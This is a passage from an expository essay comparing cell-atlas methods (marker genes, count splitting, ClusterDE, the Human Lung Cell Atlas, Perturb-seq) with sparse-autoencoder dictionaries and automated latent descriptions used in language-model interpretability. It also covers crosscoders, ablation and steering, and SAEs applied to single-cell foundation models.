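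Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the mixed case with two artificial models that had 2,048 concepts between them, 102 of which were private to one model. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the private concepts later than the shared ones, and an ordinary crosscoder missed more of them, especially when it had fewer latents than there were concepts. To address this, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Latents in one model's part cannot help reconstruct the other model's activations, so using them for shared concepts does not reduce the training error any further. This version recovered more of the private concepts, but it usually also produced more false positives, such as shared concepts listed as private.

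They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reserving 5% of the dictionary for private latents. Qwen's private latents included several for narratives favourable to the Chinese government, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. An ordinary crosscoder found only a single broad latent for the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and it was less clearly private. An auditor would want to know about these differences, so over-correction could do more harm here than in a cell atlas, whose users mainly want the common types. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that for safety work a false alarm does less harm than a missed concept. False alarms can still mislead, though, and Sinha and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the pressure for sparsity can produce latents that look private to one model but aren't.

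Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, determine how much to reserve during training. Their method uses one encoder and one common dictionary for all the models, plus a private dictionary for each. Every latent j has a gate, gⱼ, between 0 and 1. The common dictionary receives the latent's strength multiplied by gⱼ, and the private one receives it multiplied by 1 − gⱼ. A penalty proportional to gⱼ(1 − gⱼ) pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. A projection gives all the models' activations the same number of dimensions, and each latent in the common dictionary then has the same direction for every model, unlike in SharedSAE.

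They tested this only on image models. For three of these, the common and private dictionaries together explained 60% of the variance, the common dictionary alone explained 54%, and separate SAEs explained 71%. They later added a fourth model, CLIP, keeping the common dictionary frozen. The common dictionary explained about half of CLIP's variance, and a new private dictionary raised the total to 83%, so a large part of what CLIP represents lay outside the common dictionary.

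This arrangement resembles scVI, where the code describes the cell and the batch label accounts for the rest, except that here a dictionary people can read accounts for the rest. It also shares scVI's weakness. Part of the loss trains the common dictionary to reconstruct everything by itself, which favours classing concepts as common. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that the division depends on the strength of the gate penalty, which they can set only by trial and error.

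A better test of all these methods would follow the example of Lotfollahi and colleagues, who removed alpha cells from an atlas and checked whether the cells formed a separate group when added back. Researchers could fine-tune one real model on an invented concept, train a common dictionary on that model and several others, and check whether the dictionary includes an entry for the concept.

### Which units recur

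The inventory view predicts that the same units will turn up in every run and every model, and about half of the latents in GPT-2's dictionaries come close to that. The strongest support for the view so far is the contrast with the random copy of GPT-2, which shows that the recurrence depends on something the model learned. Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts a stable core of common concepts. But the view's practical promise was a complete list, and that now looks less likely. Longer training doesn't remove the unstable latents, and the methods that produce the most agreement are the ones most likely to leave out what is peculiar to one model.

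Published overlap figures depend on the SAE's design, its size and the matching rule, so their wide range is unsurprising on the convention view. SharedSAE could be a good example of a useful convention. Three SharedSAE runs from different seeds explained almost exactly the same amount of variance, but that shows only that they reconstruct equally well. If their entries differ, any one of the three lists could still serve as a standard, provided everyone used the same one.

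The region that the unstable latents occupy recurs, even though the individual latents do not. This supports the anti-list view that individual entries are suspect, but it also suggests an explanation other than the usual two, that the method is unreliable or that no list exists. Two SAEs can disagree about every latent in a region and still both be right that the model uses that region. A catalogue could record the region as one entry and note that its internal divisions are arbitrary, though somebody would still have to decide where to draw the boundaries between regions.

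## Naming the entries and checking the names

Cell clusters that recur across laboratories and latents that reappear in every training run still need names. Biologists name clusters from their marker genes, and interpretability researchers usually have a language model name latents from example texts. The earlier results on random data and on a random copy of GPT-2 showed that both methods can produce names even when there is nothing to name, so researchers have to check the names separately.

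### Finding marker genes

To find a cluster's marker genes, software compares each gene's activity in the cluster with its activity in other cells. It then ranks the genes by p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the gene were equally active in both groups. The analyst looks up the top genes in the literature and picks the cell type that best fits them.

Some cell types share their most obvious markers. In *Guided construction of single cell reference for human and mouse lung*, Guo, Morley and colleagues (2023) give the example of goblet cells and the mucous cells of the lung's glands. Both produce mucus and use the gene *MUC5B*, but only goblet cells use *MUC5AC*. *MUC5AC* is therefore a negative marker for the gland cells, meaning that its absence distinguishes them from goblet cells.

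A negative marker is weak evidence about a single cell because the chemistry misses much of its RNA. If a cell contains ten copies of an RNA and the chemistry has a 10% chance of capturing each one, the count will be zero about 35% of the time. But in a cluster of 100 such cells, the counts would almost never all be zero, so negative markers work much better for clusters.

### Testing a cluster with the data that formed it

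The usual p-values assume that the clusters are biologically real, as Luecken and Theis point out. But the software formed the clusters by looking for groups that differ in those same genes. In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 cells with five genes. They drew every cell from the same distribution, so there were no cell types to find. After a clustering method divided the cells into two groups, all five genes had small p-values.

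Suppose one gene's activity in 500 identical cells varies only by chance, along a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Clustering splits the cells into an upper and a lower half, which average about 0.8 and −0.8. A standard t-test comparing the halves then gives a value of about 30, where 2 would usually count as significant, even though the difference comes entirely from sorting the cells.

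Holding back half of the cells for the test does not solve this. The analyst would use the first half to find a rule, such as "above or below zero", and then apply it to the second half. But applying the rule means sorting those cells by the gene's activity, the same values the test will use, so the difference is again about 1.6.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore split each cell's RNA counts, a method they call count splitting. In the simplest version, the software randomly assigns each RNA copy to one of two tables with equal probability. A goblet cell with 40 copies of *Tff3* might end up with 22 in the first table and 18 in the second. Both tables contain every cell, so the analyst can cluster the cells with the first and test the genes with the second.

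This works if each count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting independent random events. With a mean of λ, the probability of getting a copies in the first table and b in the second is

e^(−λ) λ^(a+b)/(a+b)! × (a+b)!/(a! b!) × (1/2)^(a+b)

= [e^(−λ/2) (λ/2)^a/a!] × [e^(−λ/2) (λ/2)^b/b!].

The second line is the product of two factors, one for each table, so the two tables are independent. Chance variation that pushes a cell into one cluster in the first table doesn't affect its counts in the second.

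Real counts only roughly follow this distribution. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a statistical review, tried the method on 1,000 blood cells of a single type, CD14+ monocytes, so the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ordinary testing made them far too small. Count splitting brought them closer to an even spread but still left too many small ones. The review also warns that slightly different ways of preparing the monocyte data gave very different results, so the comparison does not rank the methods precisely.

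They then mixed monocytes with B cells, which are clearly different. Ordinary testing gave p-values below 0.01 for 800 of 1,000 genes. Count splitting did so for 714, of which 703 were among the 800. Circular testing therefore does the most harm when the clusters are doubtful, which is when an analyst most needs the test. According to the review, the practice remains common, and the introductory tutorial for Seurat, a popular software package, still follows it.

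Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ClusterDE*, take a different approach. Their software simulates cells of a single type, matching the real data in each gene's average and variance and in the correlations between genes. It then divides both the real and the simulated cells into two clusters and tests every gene in each dataset. A gene's contrast score is

−log p(real) + log p(simulated).

With base-10 logarithms, a gene with a p-value of 10⁻²⁰ in the real data and 10⁻¹⁸ in the simulation scores only 2, because clustering a single type produces nearly as large a difference. A gene with p-values of 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻³ scores 57. The software reports genes that score above a cutoff, which it sets to limit the expected share of false discoveries.

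Song and colleagues tried this on five datasets that each contained a single cell line. Seurat's standard procedure and count splitting both found thousands of marker genes. ClusterDE found none in 22 of 25 combinations of dataset and statistical test. In a later example from *ClusterDE*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) took two clusters of CD14+ monocytes that Seurat had found in blood. No marker genes remained after the correction.

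The two corrections test partly different things. Count splitting tests whether a gene differs between two groups of cells, whatever those groups are. ClusterDE tests whether it differs more than it would if a single cell type had been split in two. In the two cancer cell lines that CHOIR split, for example, the genes that separate dividing from non-dividing cells do differ, so count splitting would be right to report them. But they are not markers of two cell types, so an analyst who wants to name types needs ClusterDE, the stricter test.

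### The Human Lung Cell Atlas

Laboratories can use different names for the same cells even when their marker genes are valid. The best evidence comes from the Human Lung Cell Atlas, which Sikkema, Ramírez-Suástegui and colleagues (2023) described in *An integrated cell atlas of the lung in health and disease*. It combines 49 datasets, with 2.4 million cells from 486 people. Its core is 14 datasets of healthy tissue, with 584,444 cells from 107 people, and the researchers mapped the other datasets onto it.

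The laboratories had already labelled their own cells, but in different amounts of detail. The atlas's hierarchy has five levels, running from broad groups such as "immune" to types such as "naive CD4 T cell". About 94% of the cells had a label at the third level, but only 7% had one at the fifth.

The team compared 12 integration methods using the scIB benchmark and chose scANVI, which had the highest overall score. The choice mattered most for three rare cell types in the airways: ionocytes, tuft cells and neuroendocrine cells. By the original labels, these made up 0.08%, 0.01% and 0.02% of the core, respectively, and the laboratories had identified them in only seven, two and four of the 14 datasets. They formed three separate clusters with scANVI but not with Harmony or Seurat's method, so an atlas built with either of those might have had no entries for them.

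But one of the coarse cell-type labels that scANVI received was "rare". This may have helped it separate rare cells from common ones, but would not have helped it tell the three rare types apart.

After integration, the researchers divided the core into 94 clusters and measured how much the original labels disagreed within each. They used entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of the cluster's cells with a given label. H is 0 if all the cells have the same label. If 75% have one label and 25% have another, it is about 0.56, and the team counted anything above this as substantial disagreement. By this measure, 33 of the 94 clusters had conflicting labels. In the immune cluster with the most disagreement, many of the cells labelled as monocytes or macrophages were in fact type 2 dendritic cells.

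Entropy can't detect a mistake that every laboratory makes, since a cluster whose labels are all wrong in the same way has zero entropy. The team therefore had six lung experts review all the clusters, including those without conflicts. The experts used the original labels and the marker genes to agree on 61 cell types. The new labels matched the original ones for 41% of cells, gave more detail for 28% and contradicted the original label for 31%.

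In 18 of the 61 types, most of the cells were originally mislabelled. Biologists already knew 12 of these types, so the laboratories had not simply lacked a name for them. For each of the 12, most of the experts agreed on the new name or differed only in how specific it should be. This is good evidence that combining the data made the cells easier to recognise, but weaker evidence that the new names are correct, because the experts all saw the same clusters and original labels.

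The atlas also includes marker genes for each cell type, which the researchers selected for consistency between people. They averaged each gene's activity over all the cells of one type in one sample, so that a sample with thousands of cells counted no more than a sample with ten. A marker had to be active in at least 80% of the samples containing that type and, on average, in at least half of the type's cells in each sample. It also had to be active in at most 20% of the averages for other types. For many types no gene passed these tests across the whole atlas, so the team searched again within broad groups, such as immune cells, and relaxed the rules for types that still had no markers. A marker found within a broad group identifies a type only if the analyst already knows that the cell belongs to that group.

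Many healthy samples can also correct the meaning of a marker. An earlier study of lung cancer had proposed *ACKR1* as a marker of blood-vessel cells associated with tumours. When Sikkema and colleagues mapped that study's cells onto the atlas, they found that healthy vein cells commonly use the gene too. The difference in the original study could have been statistically valid, but the study had so few vessel cells that a marker of veins appeared to be linked to cancer.

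On the inventory view, names should improve with better data and more careful labelling. The rare airway cells and the misnamed dendritic cells fit this expectation. Regulatory T cells don't fit it yet, because they did not form a separate cluster even in this atlas. The researchers think data that measure more than RNA might separate them.

### Copying the names to new cells

Biologists can use reference mapping to copy the atlas's labels to a new dataset. Sikkema and colleagues tested this with scArches on a recent dataset from healthy lungs. They labelled each cell by a vote among its 50 nearest neighbours, and marked it as unknown if more than 30% of the vote went against the winning label. The method labelled 68% of the cells correctly and 14% incorrectly, and marked the other 18% as unknown, so about 83% of the labels it assigned were correct. The unknown cells included red blood cells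 and cartilage cells, which have no entry in the core, and cells partway between two types.

The dataset also contained regulatory T cells, which have no entry in the core. Because they closely resemble cells that do, the software mostly labelled them as ordinary T cells or natural killer cells. Some of the 14% may not be errors. The atlas has an entry for a kind of secretory cell that the new dataset's makers divided between club and goblet cells, and comparing labels can't show which classification is right.

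For the full atlas, the team chose a stricter uncertainty cutoff of 20% by comparing copied labels with the existing labels in 12 datasets. At this cutoff, the software kept 88% of the labels that matched and about half of those that didn't. Some of the mismatches were mistakes in the original labels, but low uncertainty is still far from a guarantee that a copied label is correct.

High uncertainty can also point to new biology. In patients with pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, the software's uncertainty was higher for two cell types involved in the scarring than for the same types in healthy people from the same study. Genes linked to the disease were also unusually active in the patients' cells with the highest uncertainty.

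Guo and colleagues were stricter when they built a separate reference for the lung. They began with a dictionary of known cell types and their markers, and chose 8,080 cells that fitted its entries especially well. Two programs then labelled the remaining cells by comparing them with these examples, and the team kept only those on which both programs agreed. The final reference contains 347,970 of the original 505,256 cells, a loss of almost a third. This filter should make the labels more reliable, but it may also remove cells that fall between two types. The reference has 48 human cell types, compared with 61 in the Human Lung Cell Atlas, although the two projects share some data.

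General-purpose language models can also name a cell type when given a cluster's top marker genes and the tissue they came from. This makes it quick to search the literature, but the model's answer depends on the markers it is given. If an analyst has split one population of monocytes in two and found spurious markers for each half, a model may well supply two names. A fair test should therefore include false clusters, for which the right answer is that there is nothing new to name. Agreement with published labels is also a limited measure of accuracy. In the lung data, a language model that reproduced every original label would have contradicted the experts on 31% of the cells.

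### How a latent gets its description

Automatically naming a latent takes two steps. First, a language model reads some of the texts on which the latent is most active, usually with the active words marked, and writes a short description. Then a second model, or the same one in a new session, receives only the description and some texts that weren't used to write it. It predicts which of these texts activate the latent, or how strongly, and the description's score reflects how well the predictions match the real activations.

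Testing on new texts avoids the simplest kind of circularity, much as count splitting does for genes. Researchers can split texts more easily than cells, because the SAE already defines the latent and they can compute its activation on any text. But the score still depends heavily on which texts they choose.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 texts are in French, and 100 of those are recipes. One latent is active on all the French texts but most strongly on the recipes, so its description is "French recipes". Another is active only on the recipes, but its description is "French text". The researchers test each description on ten of the texts that activate the latent most strongly and ten random texts on which it is inactive.

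| Latent is active on | Description | Expected accuracy in the test | Share of the latent's texts that fit the description | Share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All French texts | "French recipes" | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| French recipes only | "French text" | Over 99% | 100% | 10% |

Both descriptions are badly wrong, yet they pass the test almost perfectly. The test misses the first mistake because the only activating texts it includes are those on which the latent is strongest. Adding texts with weak and medium activation would reveal the mistake. The test misses the second mistake because hardly any of the random texts are in French. Catching it requires near misses, such as French news reports, which play much the same role as a negative marker for cells.

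The singular-or-plural latents that Smith found in small models resemble the first row. Feature absorption is even harder to detect. The "starts with S" latent that was inactive on "short" would score well on almost any random sample of words, because few would be exceptions.

### Four measures instead of one

A single score can't distinguish these mistakes. FADE, a framework for evaluating descriptions, uses four measures:

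- Clarity is whether the description is precise enough for a language model to write new texts that activate the latent.
- Responsiveness is whether the latent is more active on existing texts that fit the description than on other texts.
- Purity is whether the latent's strong activations occur only on texts that fit.
- Faithfulness is whether changing the latent's strength makes the named concept appear more or less in what the model writes.

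The "French recipes" description would have high clarity, because new French recipes would strongly activate the latent. It would have lower purity, because other French texts also activate the latent. The "French text" description would have low responsiveness, because most French texts do not activate the latent. Establishing faithfulness requires intervening on the model, so example texts alone cannot do it.

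Ognev and colleagues used FADE to test whether one description of a latent in their shared dictionary could serve four language models. In one version, they chose the example texts using all four models together and wrote a single description. In another, they wrote a separate description from each model's strongest texts. They compared scores only for pairs of description and model with a clarity of at least 0.9.

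Among latents that already had a clear description, the single descriptions scored about as well as descriptions of latents in separate SAEs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse names, but the result applies only to those latents. The researchers therefore say the share of descriptions that pass the cutoff depends on the labelling method as well as the dictionary.

### Good descriptions of random models

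A description can be accurate even if the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and others, which found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights can produce latents with plausible automatic descriptions.

One likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different activations. An SAE can therefore have a latent for a single word, and a language model can describe that latent correctly. That description would pass a prediction test because it matches the texts that activate the latent. Researchers would learn something from it about the model's input, but nothing about what training had added.

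This closely resembles the marker genes that Luecken and Theis found in random data, and researchers could use a similar remedy by running the same procedure on a random copy of the model and comparing the scores. If 60% of descriptions scored above 0.9 for the trained model and 40% did for the random one, the 60% would be much less impressive. ClusterDE can correct each gene separately because the real and simulated cells have the same genes. A trained model's latents have no such counterparts in a random model, so comparing scores is better for judging a whole dictionary than for rejecting individual names.

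For individual latents, reappearance in other training runs is a better guide, and the descriptions partly reflect it. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, stable latents had higher description scores than unstable ones, and 4.5 times as many stable latents had perfect scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with an accuracy of 0.88. A description that refers only to substrings or punctuation may therefore be a warning that the latent is unstable.

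### When the data are cells and the units are latents

Both naming problems arise when researchers apply SAEs to models of cells. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) applies them to scVI and to scGPT, a larger network trained on cell data. The examples that activate a latent most strongly are cells, which people can't read like text, so the researchers had to work out which genes made each latent active.

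They could have looked for ordinary marker genes by comparing cells that activate the latent with cells that don't. But a gene can differ between these groups without affecting the latent. Instead, they take a cell that strongly activates the latent and find the most similar cell that doesn't activate it at all. They copy the second cell's value for one gene into the first cell and run the model again. The gene's score is

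strength in the original cell − strength after the swap.

If the strength falls from 5 to 1, the gene scores 4. If it falls only to 4.9, the gene scores 0.1, even if it is a strong statistical marker. To make the scores more reliable, the researchers average them over ten cells, each with three similar cells for comparison.

An immunologist then tried to interpret 20 random latents and 20 random neurons from each model without knowing which were which. The latents were easier to interpret, and some had clear meanings, such as muscle cells or the release of signals that attract immune cells. The researchers also searched automatically for known biological processes involving the highest-scoring genes. Nearly half of the latents still had no interpretation from either approach.

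Claye and colleagues suggest that some of these latents may represent biology nobody has described yet. Others may be mixtures or artifacts, and the study can't distinguish these cases. A language model asked to describe the same latents might have written a description for every one, which would have made the catalogue look more complete but no more informative.

### Which checks interpretability already uses

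Interpretability researchers already use some version of each check that the lung atlases rely on, though often a weaker one.

| Check | In cell atlases | For latents |
|---|---|---|
| Negative evidence | Guo and colleagues use the absence of *MUC5AC* to separate two mucus-producing types | Description tests include inactive texts, but random ones are often too easy; Claye and colleagues compare against the most similar inactive cells |
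| An "unknown" label | Sikkema and colleagues mark a cell as unknown when its neighbours disagree | Ognev and colleagues set aside descriptions with a clarity below 0.9 |
| Several annotators | Six experts reviewed the lung clusters; Guo and colleagues required two programs to agree | Ognev and colleagues tried separate descriptions based on each model's strongest texts |
| Recorded evidence | Published marker genes for each type, with the rules for choosing them | Example texts and test scores, when researchers publish them with the description |

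An "unknown" label would be easy to add, since description tests already produce a score that could serve as a cutoff. Some latents would then go unnamed, and their share would be worth publishing too. The lung data show that a cutoff also needs calibration. Researchers would have to measure how many wrong descriptions pass it, using latents whose meaning they have established in some other way.

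Independent annotators are harder to find. Two language models may have learned from much of the same text, and if both read the same 20 examples, they can easily make the same mistake. Their agreement would be more convincing if each model read a different sample of texts, including weak activations and near misses. Keeping both descriptions when the models disagree would let later users see which names are in doubt, just as the lung experts could see where to look from the conflicting labels in 33 clusters.

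## Testing whether the entries have causal effects

Posner and colleagues use a barometer to illustrate why correlation alone doesn't explain anything: a falling reading reliably signals a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring rain. Catalogue entries have the same problem. *Tff3* marks goblet cells, but a goblet cell that stopped using the gene might remain a goblet cell. Similarly, a latent can track French text perfectly while the model's later layers get their information about the language from somewhere else. To find out whether an entry does anything, researchers have to change it and observe the effect.

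### Switching off genes one at a time

Biologists do this on a large scale with Perturb-seq, which combines gene silencing with single-cell RNA sequencing. They add thousands of different guide molecules to a large population of cells, aiming for one guide per cell. Each guide leads a modified CRISPR protein to a particular gene, and the protein largely stops the cell from copying that gene into RNA. This form of silencing, CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), doesn't alter the DNA sequence. The biologists then sequence each cell's RNA, identify its guide, and compare the cells that received a given guide with control cells. *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to the whole genome.

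In August 2026, Gladstone Institutes (2026) announced a much larger map, published in *Cell*. The researchers silenced nearly 12,800 genes, one by one, in human T cells taken from blood donors. They screened 33.4 million cells and kept 22 million. The public dataset record, *Genome-scale perturb-seq in primary human CD4+ T cells* (2026), lists four donors and three stimulation conditions. The cells kept average about 1,700 per gene, or about 140 per gene for each donor and condition.

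The effects of silencing a gene depended heavily on the condition. According to Gladstone Institutes, the circuits that genes form operate very differently in resting T cells and in those fighting an infection. A gene can therefore seem unimportant if biologists test it at the wrong time. The researchers also compared the changes they caused with T cell states in existing atlases of many people, and identified genes that help control how helper T cells specialise and age. The comparison suggests possible causes for states that an atlas only describes.

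In a second screen of the same kind of T cell, silencing a gene often had little visible effect. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* covers 7,664 genes and about two million cells, with a median of 402 cells per gene. Silencing a gene changed the activity of about 13 others on average, but Claringbould (2026) reports in a summary of the project, *New paper mapping the effect of immune SNPs in CD4+ T cells*, that only 12% of the silenced genes changed more than ten others.

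The other 88% may do more than the experiment detected. About a fifth of the guides did not measurably reduce their own target. Another gene may compensate for the missing one, and small effects are hard to detect in a few hundred cells.

### Switching latents off and turning them up

Interpretability researchers have two similar tools. In ablation they set a latent's strength to zero, and in steering they raise or lower it to push the model's output in some direction. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies of SAEs and explain how to make such an edit without damaging the rest of the activation. If a latent has direction d and the researcher changes its strength from f to f′, the activation x becomes

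x′ = x + (f′ − f)d.

An alternative is to change an entry's strength, use the SAE to rebuild the whole activation, and insert the result into the model. This also deletes whatever the SAE did not capture, because an SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly.

The earlier example of a French comment in computer code shows how much this can matter. The activation was (1.8, −1.6), and the SAE gave French a strength of 1.8 and code only 0.2. A researcher now ablates the French latent.

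| Procedure | Resulting activation |
|---|---|
| No edit | (1.8, −1.6) |
| Ablate French and insert the SAE's reconstruction | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| Ablate French and leave the rest alone | (0, −1.6) |

Most of the information about code is in the second number. Inserting the reconstruction almost erases that number, so the model may make mistakes in code. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the French latent helps with programming.

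Even a clean edit can mislead, as shown by a 2024 counterexample from Makelov and others that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. To illustrate it, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every text, although a later layer would make the model write French if this number were ever positive. Some other mechanism determines which language the model actually writes.

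A researcher tests the direction (1, 1)/√2. The French activation, (1, 0), has a strength of 1/√2 along it, and the English one, (−1, 0), has a strength of −1/√2. Giving the English text the French strength adds

√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1),

which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is now positive, and the model writes French. This direction predicts the language and controls the output, but the model never used it before the edit.

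Ablation can also miss a real causal effect. If two latents each carry enough information for the later layers, ablating either one alone may change nothing even though the model uses both. Gene knockouts have the same problem when another gene can do the missing gene's job.

Researchers can rule out some errors by comparing an edit with a random one of equal size, keeping its strength within the range that occurs naturally, and measuring its effects on unrelated tasks. The last check matters for safety because, in a 2024 experiment cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, permanently strengthening latents for refusing requests could impair unrelated abilities. Effects can also depend on the wording of a prompt. In one study of how Gemma 2 2B judges film reviews, the same kind of intervention improved a standard accuracy measure by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

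### Latents against simpler methods

Even if a latent affects the output, finding it may not have been worth the effort, because a simpler method might do the same job better. For steering, the usual alternative is the difference in means. To make a model write in French, a researcher averages its activations on French texts, subtracts the average for other texts, and adds the result to new activations. This method needs labelled examples but no dictionary.

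On CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that checks whether the output is in the right language and still relevant, this method scored 84.5 with Llama 3.1 8B. The same procedure applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods used different layers of the model, so the use of an SAE may not explain all of the gap.

For detection, the alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, the method Nanda came to favor. How well SAEs compare depends on how good the probe is. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which SAE-based classifiers did well against a probe that read only the activation of the last word. Kantamneni and others found, also in 2025, that much of the apparent advantage of these classifiers depended on the choice of baseline, and that it shrank when ordinary probes could use every word. The difference in probes doesn't fully explain the disagreement,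 since both studies considered ways of combining information from multiple words.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar result outside language, in a model of neutrino detector data. A linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for that task.

Proponents of SAEs reply that these comparisons leave out discovery, which Bricken and colleagues had claimed as an advantage of dictionaries. Peng and others make this argument in a 2025 paper that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite. In the neutrino model, for instance, the SAE found separate latents for clean and auxiliary detector activity. Principal component analysis, which also needs no labels, had combined the two in one direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a probe when the target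 is known, and using an SAE when a reusable vocabulary would help with many questions.

This division of labour is reasonable, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use a catalogue for safety. An auditor probably needs the catalogue only when they don't already know which danger to look for. They must then rely on the SAE to find the right concept, and a good score on known concepts is only indirect evidence that it will.

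The more serious challenge is that barely trained dictionaries score nearly as well as fully trained ones on causal edits, as they do on other common tests. The barely trained dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* were SAEs in which the researchers fixed some of the weights at random values or kept the directions close to their random starting points. The editing test was RAVEL, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes as an attempt to change one attribute of a target without affecting related things. A good edit might make a model place Paris in Italy without changing its answers about Lyon.

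The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on this test and the fully trained ones 0.72, so a high editing score is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the units the model uses. The scores may be this close because an edit can combine many latents, which means no single latent has to match a concept.

### A catalogue of models of cells

Single-cell foundation models, which are large networks trained on the RNA of millions of cells, connect the two fields. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* describes two of them, Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer receives a list of a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the activity levels. Both learn by predicting hidden genes or activity levels. Each gene in each cell gets its own activation, as each word does in a language model, and an SAE can decompose these activations.

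In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an SAE on every layer of both models and catalogued 82,525 latents in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. To name a latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and looked for known pathways and interactions that include unusually many of them. About 52% of the Geneformer latents and 31% of the scGPT latents had a match. For example, one latent was most active on *MKI67*, *CENPF* and other genes that cells use when dividing. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports a match for about 64% of latents in a third model, compared with about 34% of the raw dimensions of that model's activations.

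The total of more than 107,000 is less impressive than it sounds. Kendiukhov infers that Geneformer packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of over 70 to one, by adding up 18 layers that each have their own activations and dictionary. Within a layer there are at most 4,608 latents for 1,152 dimensions, a four-to-one ratio that Kendiukhov chose before training. The catalogue may also list the same concept once for every layer.

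To test whether Geneformer uses the latents, Kendiukhov then ablated 50 well-annotated ones from layer 11 and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Ablating a latent typically changed predictions 2.36 times as much for genes that fitted its name as for other genes. For one latent, the ratio was 114.5.

Part of this result is built into the test. A latent is named for the genes on which it is most active, and ablating it directly changes only the activations where it is active. The predictions for those genes should therefore change most, even if the name describes the latent poorly. A stricter test would compare genes that fit the name with genes that don't, using only genes on which the latent is equally active.

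The ratio for scGPT was 0.98, so ablation had no specific effect. This ratio is probably an underestimate, because Kendiukhov no longer had the original activity levels and gave every gene the same value.

### What the model uses and what is true of cells

Unlike most language-model researchers, Kendiukhov could also compare the catalogue with experiments on the things the model represents. The comparison used cells from the screen by Replogle and colleagues and covered 100 genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. For each gene, Kendiukhov gave Geneformer 20 cells in which biologists had silenced that gene and looked for latents that were stronger or weaker than in control cells.

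For 92 of the 100 silenced genes, at least one latent responded. When the silenced gene encodes a transcription factor, the responding latents should represent the genes that factor controls. Kendiukhov checked this against TRRUST, a database of known targets, and only three of the 48 transcription factors passed.

The cells came from a single leukaemia line, so the SAE might have been trained on too little variety. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. At layer 11 the number of passes rose to five, but none of the original three was among them. A real signal should have survived at least partly, so some or all of these passes may be due to chance.

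Kendiukhov concludes that the weakness lies in Geneformer and not in the SAEs. But the second experiment changed only the SAEs' training data, so their size or sparsity could also be the cause. TRRUST is incomplete, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and 20 cells per gene is few compared with the hundreds used in the T cell screens. It would help to run the same test directly on the RNA counts, because if the known targets didn't stand out there either, we could conclude little about Geneformer from the failure.

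Other evidence does suggest that the problem lies in the models. Posner and colleagues cite a study in which single-cell foundation models predicted the effects of perturbations no better than simpler methods did, a test that doesn't involve SAEs.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated each of 120 Geneformer latents and recorded which latents in later layers changed, finding 52,116 links. Among links where both latents had annotations, 53% joined latents that shared at least one biological term. For example, a first-layer latent for DNA repair affected one for the structures that pull chromosomes apart. In 80% of cases, ablating the first latent weakened the second. Kendiukhov confusingly calls these links inhibitory, although the weakening means that the first latent normally strengthens the second.

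When Kendiukhov compared the model's gene-level effects with real CRISPRi experiments, the direction of change matched 56.4% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

The ablations and the links are evidence about how Geneformer makes its predictions, while the comparisons with silenced genes are evidence about whether those predictions reflect how cells work. A model can predict well by learning which genes tend to be active together, without learning which one controls the others. A perfect catalogue of such a model would list those correlations because, as Posner and colleagues put it, "interpretability research is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*".

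This is a severe limitation for a biologist hoping to discover how genes are regulated. It is less of a problem for a safety researcher, who needs to know what a language model has learned and how it behaves, including its errors. If a model relies on a false stereotype, the catalogue should contain it.

Removing technical effects from cell data is a less demanding use. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that altering latents in scGPT, Geneformer and a third model, scFoundation, reduced technical effects in the output while preserving the main biological signal. This is compatible with Kendiukhov's result, because a model can separate technical from biological variation without representing which genes control which.

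Confounding is still a problem for such edits, because a latent that seems technical could also carry the effect of a disease. The edits would also have to compete with existing tools. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* reports that Harmony removed batch effects better than the foundation models did without further training for the task.

### The same input, twice

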